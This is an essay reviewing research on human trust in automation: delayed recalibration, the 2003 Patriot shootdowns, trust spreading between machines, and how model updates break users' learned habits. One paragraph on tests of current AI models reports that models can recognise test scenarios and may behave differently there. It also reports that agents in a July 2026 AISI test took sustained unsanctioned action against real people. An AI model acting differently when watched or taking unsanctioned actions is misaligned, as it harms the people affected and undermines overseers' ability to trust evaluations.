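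Trust also affects how often people check a machine. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and so less often when they trusted it. If good experience in the old surroundings leads an operator to check one case in twenty instead of one in two, the operator will take about 850 cases instead of 85 to notice that reliability has fallen from 95% to 85%.

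Sometimes the operator never learns the outcome. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people then judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Agreement is some evidence of the machine's accuracy, but it is weaker when the operator is less accurate. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. By watching for disagreement, an operator who is right 95% of the time would need about 79 cases to get 20-to-1 evidence that the machine's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%. One who is right 80% of the time would need about 311. One who is guessing learns nothing this way, because they will agree with the machine half the time whatever its accuracy.

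It is sensible for a person to judge a machine by how often it agrees with them when they are confident, but this shortcut fails if the new conditions mislead both in the same way. Fog, for example, may hide a pedestrian from both a car's camera and its driver, so the two would still agree often even though both had become less accurate.

### Experiments with changing reliability

Operators in the pasteurisation plant could leave three controllers on automatic or run them by hand. Lee and Moray published the early results in 1992. Trust rose steadily while the system ran at 75% to 80% efficiency, fell when faults occurred, and recovered soon afterwards. Lee found that both brief and continuous faults affected trust gradually, over several trials.

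This kind of delay creates miscalibration even in people who notice every error. Suppose that on each trial an operator's trust moves 30% of the way from its old level towards the performance just seen. If performance drops by 25 points and stays there, trust is still 17.5 points too high after one trial and 6 points too high after four. When the machine recovers, the same delay leaves trust too low for a while.

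The delay also matters for reliance. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. But trouble was easier to notice in the plant because operators could watch the process directly, and they may have much less to see during a distribution shift.

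Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada studied gradual changes in an automated aid's reliability in an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2024. In each of 300 trials, 98 participants judged whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The colours were split 51 to 49, and the aid recommended an answer every time. According to the cover story, participants were testing soil at six locations, and the instructions warned that the aid's accuracy might vary with local conditions. For 45 people, its reliability fell from 100% to 50%, dropping ten points with each new location. For the other 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. Everyone rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

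Trust in the declining aid fell, but with a delay. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and kept falling until the aid was perfect. Yet the accuracy of participants with the improving aid rose as the aid got better. They seem to have kept using its advice at least some of the time while rating it lower and lower, another case in which ratings did not match behaviour.

The researchers suspected that the aid had started out too unreliable to be useful, so they recruited 49 more people and gave them an aid that started at 70% reliability. This time trust ratings rose with reliability for the first four locations and then levelled off. But participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even during the last 150 trials, when the aid made no errors and they could have scored 100% by copying it.

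The researchers recommend that automation be about 70% reliable when people first use it. Two starting points are thin evidence for that recommendation, and the design makes it hard to say why the first group's trust never recovered. Participants received no feedback about their own answers or the aid's, so they could judge the aid only against their own view of a pattern that was almost evenly split and on screen for 1.2 seconds. The researchers also found that trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. This is what one would expect if people judged the aid by whether it agreed with them, because someone who has little idea of the answer can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

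People are slow to react to small declines too. In an earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues, which the Dalhousie researchers discuss, participants completed 30 trials with a perfect aid and then 30 each at 90%, 80% and 70% reliability, in random order. Trust fell steadily only at 70%. At 80%, the aid would have made about six errors in 30 trials, and an ideal observer would have known from the first error that it was no longer perfect.

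Failing to recalibrate trust after a change may not always matter. Merritt and colleagues varied an aid's reliability between 80% and 95% and found that how well people calibrated their trust had little to do with how well they performed. One likely reason is that the best decision often stays the same across such a range. If an operator working alone is right 75% of the time, accepting the machine's advice is the better choice at both 95% and 80% reliability. Calibration matters most when a machine that was more accurate than its operator becomes less accurate than the operator.

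A success rate measured under old conditions may also keep supporting trust after users have begun to see a model do worse, because stated and observed accuracy both affect trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found both effects in large randomised experiments. The researchers told members of the public how accurate a model had been on test data, then let them see how it did in use. They measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's.

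Experiments on people working with AI have often used only familiar cases. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that this set-up limits what such teams can achieve, and it tested people on unfamiliar cases as well because AI performs worse on them. People can contribute more on unfamiliar cases if their own skill declines less than the machine's, but an operator who has learned to accept every answer will not add anything.

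### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years and had warned about its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

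In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of every kind, where it is far more likely to misidentify a target. So the Army's developers had moved an automated decision rule into new surroundings before any crew used it. When the first Patriots entered service in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode.

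In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army switched the Patriot to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army was delighted with the system, although outside scientists disputed how many missiles it had stopped and there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the Army went from self-congratulation to complacency, and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. Over the following years, it shortened crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

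Operational tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes mistook one kind of target for another. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that this information never reached operators' training. Crews practised set routines in a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question". They had little practice in judging when the machine might be wrong.

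Iraq differed sharply from the war this training prepared them for. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine enemy ballistic missiles engaged in 30 days, amid about 41,000 coalition flights. It concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to these conditions. It noted that with about 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a tragedy.

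As in the chest-scan example, the same equipment could deserve near-total trust in one war and much less in another. According to Hawley's article in the *Armed Forces Journal*, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. A decision to fire was therefore right 82% of the time. If Iraq had launched a hundred times as many missiles and everything else had stayed the same, there would have been two mistakes in 902 engagements, and a decision to fire would have been right 99.8% of the time. This calculation is rough because it rests on only two mistakes.

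The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had been trained on generic threats, but not on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

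Misplaced trust was only one of the causes. The inquiry board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the Tornado had answered the encrypted query, the battery's crew would not have fired, however much they trusted their display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to their headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software defined anti-radiation missiles to include weapons from all over the world, and the definition was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board also blamed the rules of engagement, the aircraft's assigned route, and unclear instructions to aircrew about flying without identification.

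This first loss was strong evidence that something had changed. On the rough figures above, a mistaken shot is about 80 times as likely in the war that took place as in the war with a hundred times as many missiles. Commanders reacted. Hawley says that units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently so that people could take a second look before firing.

The F-18 was shot down under this new arrangement. Radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so readying a launcher amounted to an order to fire. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F-18.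 People already trusted the automation less by then and had tried to rely on it less, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, an order meant as a precaution caused a launch.

The reaction then went much further when the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

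Hawley puts little blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them to do. For the same reason, the shootdowns are not a clean example of calibrated trust failing in a new place. There is little sign that the crews' trust had ever been calibrated, even in training. They had adopted much of it from the Army, whose confidence came from an earlier war. The case does show that training under one set of conditions left people unready for another, and later tests of Patriot software support this. Hawley reports that similar errors recurred, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

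### Tests of current AI models

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined could, when prompted, reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use, and it can't rule out that this affected their behaviour. Test conditions can also differ from ordinary use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one such test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why the model Mythos 5 had done so. The incident doesn't show how often the same model would behave this way with its filters on. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents also discusses how hard it is to build tests that predict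 real-world behaviour.

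## From one machine to others in the same team

Many operators supervise several machines at once. When one machine fails, the operator has to decide whether to doubt the others too. People with *component-specific trust* judge each machine on its own record, while those with *system-wide trust* treat several machines as one unit, so a fault in one lowers their trust in all of them. The components can be separate aircraft or separate alarms on one instrument panel.

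In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper call component-specific trust the ideal, because one machine's errors then don't bias trust in an unrelated machine. That is true for unrelated machines, but if the machines run the same faulty software, an operator who judges each one only on its own record will have to discover the same fault several times.

### What pooling costs

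Suppose an operator uses two aids equally often, one always right and the other right 70% of the time. An operator who judges them only as a single system will trust each as if it were right 85% of the time, undertrusting the first by 15 percentage points and overtrusting the second by the same amount.

If the operator is right 80% of the time when working alone, the best policy is to accept the perfect aid's answers and do the other aid's job by hand. An operator who pools the two aids treats both as 85% accurate, their average, and so accepts both. Over 100 decisions with each aid, that produces 30 errors instead of 20. An operator who is right 90% of the time alone and pools the aids rejects both, which produces 20 errors instead of 10.

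In larger teams, complete pooling (judging every machine by the team's average) raises trust in the bad machine more than it lowers trust in each good one. Researchers have mostly worried about the loss of trust in good machines, which they call the *pull-down effect*. The table assumes that one aid is right 70% of the time and all the others are always right.

| Number of aids | Pooled reliability | Undertrust in each perfect aid | Overtrust in the faulty aid |
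|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

People don't always combine their trust in separate machines into a single level of trust. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, explain that researchers count any spillover of trust between components as system-wide trust. The term therefore covers both someone who trusts a good aid slightly less because another aid is worse and someone who can't tell the aids apart.

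### Experiments with two, four and eight gauges

The earliest evidence suggested that people trust each component of a system separately. In Lee and Moray's study of a pasteurisation plant, operators' trust in a faulty subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 participants each steered a simulated drone while watching two gauges for system failures. An automated aid on each gauge gave a diagnosis, which the participant could accept or ignore. The aids differed in reliability, but participants' responses suggested that they had combined their experience of both into one estimate of the whole system's reliability.

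The design had weaknesses, some of which Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge when they review this work in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* The sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. Steering the drone may also have left participants little attention to track two records.

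Rice and Geels then ran an experiment with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. Participants had no drone to steer, and the faulty aid missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Rice and colleagues report that trust was still system-wide. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable, and measured how often participants agreed with each aid. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but their pattern of agreement remained largely system-wide. Not knowing the aids' records is therefore unlikely to fully explain system-wide trust.

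Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, increased the number of gauges to eight. Seven aids were perfect and one was 70% reliable, either raising false alarms or missing real failures. The researchers separately measured *compliance*, acting when an aid signals a failure, and *reliance* in the narrow sense of leaving things alone when the aid signals nothing. Both types of error affected how people used the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect on both compliance and reliance.

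False alarms may affect trust in other machines more than misses do because false alarms are easier to notice. After a false alarm, the operator checks the gauge and finds it normal, whereas a miss is visible only to someone who was already watching the gauge. If this is right, the difference is partly due to how many errors people detected.

In their review, Lopez and colleagues link system-wide trust to slower responses, more checking and worse performance, even with the reliable components. They note that most participants in this research were students who had little experience of the system and often worked under time pressure. Only three of the studies they reviewed ran over several days, and all three found evidence of component-specific trust. People may need time or spare attention to learn each machine's record separately.

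### Experienced pilots

Research with experts fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each flew six missions with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone made an error. The pilots' trust in the other three drones didn't fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and capabilities made no significant difference either.

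In Mator and Piper's planned experiment, the faulty drone would lag behind its formation and then correct itself. If the pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, a controller would point it out. At the end of each mission, the pilot would choose one drone to attack a ground target, giving a measure of behaviour as well as ratings.

Such a small sample could easily have missed a modest drop in trust, and Lyons says the result needs replication. The fault was also brief and easy to attribute to one drone. Without a group of novices in the same simulator, we can't tell whether the pilots' experience or the task kept their trust specific to each drone.

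### Passengers who hear about a failure

Rice and colleagues tested whether people who had never used the machines would also extend their trust from one machine to another. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In half the scenarios, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that there was no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the masks' automation, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitors on a scale from −3 to +3. In a similar study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, then rated their trust in other devices such as the cruise control and antilock brakes.

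Trust in the failed device fell in both studies, and the loss spread to the other devices. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in people's average ratings in the aircraft study (a partial eta squared of 0.37) and 33% in the car study. These are large effects, but the averages include the failed device, so they overstate how much the loss spread. The size of the drop also differed between devices, so participants had not treated them all alike. In a similar airline scenario, *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports that trust in most of the unrelated devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

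Rice and colleagues looked for the type of person most prone to losing trust in devices that had not failed. Of the characteristics they considered, including age, income and education, only negative feelings about automation failures predicted this loss of trust. These feelings explained 21% of the variation among people in the aircraft study's failure group and 18% in the car study's. However, participants reported their feelings after reading about the failure and rating their trust, so the scenario may have influenced both answers.

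The loss of trust can extend to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, presented the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India. In both countries, the mask failure lowered trust in the other devices and in the pilots, flight attendants, maintenance manager and airline's chief executive. Americans gave more extreme ratings than Indians whether or not the masks had failed, which may partly reflect how people in each country use rating scales. A statistical analysis suggested that the failure affected trust partly through emotion.

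It is unclear how much the spread depends on whether the machines do related work. Passengers extended their distrust from oxygen masks to landing gear, which does an unrelated job. Operators in the pasteurisation plant kept their trust in the three subsystems separate, even though all three contributed to one process. But the operators had seen each subsystem work, while the passengers had only a story about one failure.

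### One voice or four

If people judge machines as a group because they can't easily tell them apart, designers could try to make the differences more obvious. Kluck and colleagues tried this with four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes. Lopez and colleagues report that trust was just as system-wide as with four similar drones. In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, feedback on every component helped people distinguish between them, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

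Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through an automated assistant. Half of the students heard the same voice in all four rooms. For the others, each room had its own named assistant with a different voice. The automation was perfect for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it was right only 60% of the time in the living room and remained perfect elsewhere. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

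| Average trust | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, while with one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose. The number of voices had a fairly large effect on this pattern (partial eta squared = 0.17). Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room had changed trust in the others. But a rise is the opposite of the pull-down effect, and they also consider the simpler explanation that students may have been correcting an estimate that had started too low, since the automation in those rooms was perfect.

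If so, the group with one voice ended up better calibrated. Students with four voices judged the rooms separately but still rated three perfect systems at just over 40 out of 100. Such ratings can't measure the size of the error, but they show that trust can be component-specific without being calibrated, since someone can judge machines separately and still undertrust most of them.

The voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. Both groups used it less in the living room, and neither needed it much, since the task was easy and nobody was in a hurry. A designer who copied the four voices might therefore change what people report but not how often they use the automation.

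Designers sometimes want system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that can run safely only if every subsystem works. An operator there is right to stop using the whole system when one part becomes unreliable.

### AI systems as a group

Some people generalise from one AI system to others that have a different purpose, owner and maker. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that people who watched one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms, according to a summary by Biswas and colleagues.

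Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, compared this with how people generalise from human mistakes. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had fallen from 56 to 32 after a faulty recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky.

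The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Similar stories produced almost the same gap in a nationally representative American sample (0.35) and among people with a background in technology (0.34). In a study with 502 people, Longoni and colleagues also told everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average, so that both groups had the same starting point. The gap was larger in that study, at 0.55 standard deviations.

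Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. Participants' similarity ratings supported this and statistically accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point difference between algorithms and people. Knowing more about AI didn't reduce the gap, but telling participants that the failed algorithm belonged to a group whose members had little in common removed it.

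Longoni and colleagues call the effect overgeneralisation, but comparing algorithms with people can't establish how much generalisation would be correct. Participants may have inferred too much from the algorithm's failure or too little from the person's. They argue that government systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. That is a good reason to doubt that one system's failure predicts another's, but two states could still buy the same product, and the stories didn't identify who had built either system.

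*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* also found, in four experiments, that people generalise more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. It links this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. The pattern is less consistent for moral failings. In the first study in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), with 720 people, one assistant's immoral act lowered opinions of all assistants of its type, about equally for chatbots and humans. In the second study, the effect persisted only for AI.

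AI agents that check each other's work can show a similar pattern. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) simulated teams of agents and found that some models responded to one component's failure by rechecking components that had never failed, which increases the amount of checking across the whole system. Several failures close together also produced more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. The differences between models are uncertain because each condition with failures had only ten runs.

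### Trust in a different device

Most of these studies began with a failure, but the effect of a success on trust may also spread from one machine to another. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants rated their trust in a self-driving car and a second device, watched an animation of the car parking successfully, then rated both again. For half of them, the second device was a self-driving truck that also had to park, and for the rest it was a delivery drone.

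Participants' trust in the device they hadn't yet seen at work rose, both in general (partial eta squared = 0.12) and for its particular task (0.11). It rose about equally for the truck and the drone. This contrasts with Soh's experiment, in which trust spread mainly between similar tasks. However, some participants commented that they saw driving and flying as the same kind of automatic driving.

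Okuoka and colleagues conclude that trust transferred from one device to the other, but they had no group that rated the devices twice without watching the car. Ratings might have risen anyway as people became more comfortable with the questions or the idea of self-driving vehicles. They also didn't check whether participants realised that the car and the truck were different devices. Anyone who thought they were the same machine was not transferring trust between devices.

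The researchers also varied whether an animated character seemed to operate the devices. Trust rose less when each device had its own character than when a single character moved from one to the other. This is better evidence that people's view of the machines' identity matters, because repeated rating alone wouldn't explain the difference. However, the difference appeared only for general trust, and neither arrangement differed significantly from having no character. The experiment also can't show whether the increase in trust was deserved, because the car always succeeded and the second device had no known success rate.

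Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, used a more realistic simulation. Their 48 participants wore a virtual-reality headset on a moving platform and rode in two simulated self-driving vehicles, a car and a small vehicle that travels on pavements. Each person rode in one vehicle in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and answered questions on five aspects of trust four times per session. In the morning, vehicle type had no significant effect on any of the five aspects. Hunter and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that trust can grow across different vehicles.

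The morning comparison can't show this because each person had ridden in only one vehicle. It was also small, because Hunter and colleagues analysed people who preferred cautious driving separately from those who preferred aggressive driving, leaving 12 people per vehicle in each analysis. A simple comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. In the cautious group, average trust was higher for the car on four of the five measures. To show that people trust two vehicles similarly, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would still be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

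Some of the afternoon comparisons, where transfer might have appeared, involved only six people, and Hunter and colleagues call them underpowered. The study also didn't test calibration, because they told participants that both vehicles were 100% reliable, and both drove safely throughout.

### When pooling is rational

An operator can learn about one machine from another's failure only if both might have the same fault. A simple hierarchical model makes this precise, with one level for what the machines share and another for each machine's own reliability.

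Suppose that two machines, A and B, look alike, but the operator doesn't know whether they run the same software. Let *c* be the probability that they do and therefore have the same reliability. Otherwise, each machine's reliability is unrelated to the other's. If the operator has seen only A at work,

change in trust in B = *c* × change in trust in A

Trust in B should change as much as trust in A if the machines are certainly copies (*c* = 1), and not at all if they are certainly independent (*c* = 0).

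A worked example also needs a starting expectation for the operator. Biswas and colleagues describe a standard method, the *Beta–Binomial model*, which represents a person's expectation as a number of imagined past successes and failures. An operator who expects 90% reliability might begin with 18 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures. With larger imagined numbers, real experience changes the expectation more slowly.

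Now the operator watches A make 20 decisions and get 14 right. Adding the real outcomes to the imagined ones gives 32 successes in 40, so trust in A falls from 90% to 80%. The correct trust in B depends on *c*:

| Chance that A and B are copies | Correct trust in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 0% | 90% |

The situation changes once B has a record of its own. If the operator first put the chance that the machines are copies at 50%, and then sees B get 20 out of 20 right, that chance falls to about 11% by Bayes' rule. Such different records would be unlikely if the machines had the same reliability. Trust in B should rise to about 94%, above where it started. If each machine had made 40 decisions, with A right in 28 and B right in all 40, the chance that they are copies would be about one in 290.

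By this standard, people in the gauge experiments who learned how each aid was performing had little reason to keep pooling them. Trust rose among Lopez's students with one voice, and this was in the right direction because the automation in the other three rooms kept working perfectly.

The airline passengers' loss of trust is harder to call a mistake. They had no record of the landing gear's reliability, and the same airline maintains both the landing gear and the oxygen masks. A mask failure is weak evidence of poor maintenance, which would affect both. The failure also gives passengers a reason to trust the maintenance manager less. Whether they lost *too much* trust depends on how often such faults occur together, which none of these studies measured.

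How much a failure should lower trust in other machines also depends on its cause. If a drone misses a target because its lens is cracked, there is almost no reason to trust another drone with the same software any less. But if it misses because the software can't recognise a vehicle under camouflage netting, every drone running that software will probably fail in the same way. The Patriot software's broad definition of an enemy missile, which contributed to the loss of the Tornado, was a reason to doubt every battery using it, even those that had never made a mistake.

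People can also pool too little. Suppose two independent machines each choose between two answers and are right 90% of the time. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82), so it makes sense to use one to check the other. Two copies that make the same errors always agree, so their agreement is still right only 90% of the time. An operator who treats the second copy as an independent check will overtrust the pair by almost nine percentage points.

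## When a machine is replaced or updated

An operator who has worked with a machine for a year knows its average success rate and roughly which cases it gets wrong, and they step in on those cases. A new version may make fewer errors overall but make them on cases the operator no longer checks. The team may then do worse even though the machine is better.

### How a better version can lower the team's score

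Suppose a user working alone is right 90% of the time on any kind of case, and the old version of a machine is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user has learned which 20 it fails on, overrides it there and gets 18 of them right, so the team scores 98. The developers then release a version that is right on 90 cases, made up of 72 that the old version got right and 18 that it got wrong. The table compares a user who still overrides the machine only on the original 20 cases with one who has learned where the new version fails.

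| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new failures learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 cases the old version got right | 80 | 72 | 79.2 |
| The 20 cases it got wrong | 18 | 18 | 19.8 |
| Team score | 98 | 90 | 99 |

The machine's errors fall from 20 to 10, while the team's rise from 2 to 10. The user would also score 90 by accepting every answer from the new version, or by ignoring it and working alone. The team can beat 90 only if the user knows something about where the new version fails. A release note listing the new version's accuracy as 90% would correct the user's overall trust but leave the score at 90.

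In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed ways to measure and reduce this problem. Their shorter account, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a version that is 98% accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes its errors on elderly patients.

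### Measuring compatibility

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users. A *compatible update* stays correct wherever the old version was correct, so a user can go on accepting the answers they used to accept. Few updates manage this completely, so they also define a score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

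In the example above, the compatibility score is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. A new version that is right on 90% of all cases would be expected to score about 90% if its errors were unrelated to the old version's. Even if all ten of its errors had been on cases the old version got right, the score would have been 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. A compatibility score therefore means little without the new version's accuracy.

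A fully compatible version with the same 90% accuracy would be right on all 80 cases that the old version got right and on 10 of the 20 that it got wrong. If the user kept their old habits, the team would still score 98. What the user has learned about when to trust the machine would remain valid, but the user would benefit from the improvement only after finding out which of the 20 old failures the developers had fixed.

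Not every new error matters to every user. If a doctor never trusted the old model's predictions for children, new errors on children won't mislead her. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* if it introduces no errors on cases that a particular user trusted the old version to get right, and *globally compatible* if it introduces no new errors for any user. Global compatibility is harder to achieve but doesn't require developers to know what each user believes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on this work by fitting updates to individual users, so developers could avoid giving up accuracy to protect habits a user doesn't have. But colleagues would then be working with different versions, and advice from one might not hold for another.

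Ordinary training takes no account of the old version. A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call *dissonance*:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old version got right

Suppose the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. The usual logarithmic loss is then −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the developer sets λ to 2, the loss stays at 0.51 when the old version got the case wrong but triples to 1.53 when the old version got it right. Training therefore pushes the remaining errors towards cases where users already expect them. Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding the new model for imitating the old one, but plain imitation also rewards copying the old mistakes.

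### Experiments with updates

To find out how people cope with updates, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which participants inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI assistant, Marvin. Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The player could accept the answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so players could not learn to spot them and could learn only where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

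Marvin began with 80% accuracy. At that rate, always accepting earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and so does always computing. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players got an updated Marvin with 85% accuracy. When the update was compatible, for instance because Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, players earned more than before. When it introduced new errors, they earned less than players who kept the less accurate Marvin. Their earnings dropped after the update, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

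The payments meant that an update could lower a player's earnings much more than it could raise them. A player who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed would average 3.2 cents an object, and one who knew exactly when the new Marvin failed would average only 3.4. A player who kept the old habits would average 0.2 cents if all the new errors fell on objects they had learned to accept. The incompatible update also replaced a two-feature rule with a three-feature rule, which is harder to learn and may explain some of the shortfall against players with no update. On the other hand, players learned at once whether each answer was right. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient has returned to hospital, and may go on trusting the wrong predictions in the meantime.

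Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models on 200 past cases, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. The table gives their results for a simple statistical model (logistic regression) and a small neural network. Predictive quality is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than for one who didn't, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

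| Prediction | Model | Quality before | Quality after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Failure to repay credit | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Failure to repay credit | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
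| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every update improved the model but also made it fail on at least 24% of the cases the old version had got right. The new hospital model, which had the lowest compatibility score, failed on 60% of those cases, so it can have been more accurate overall only if the old one was right on fewer than about 63% of all cases. A shift in the cut-off at which a risk becomes a prediction of death may explain part of this result, because compatibility depends on the cut-off and the quality measure ignores it. A model trained on 200 cases is also unusually crude, so updates to a mature product would probably cause fewer new errors.

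With the penalty added, Bansal and colleagues could raise compatibility considerably before predictive quality fell much. Beyond that point, further gains in compatibility reduced predictive quality more sharply. A developer who trains only for accuracy may therefore be disrupting users for very little benefit.

### Differences between current AI models

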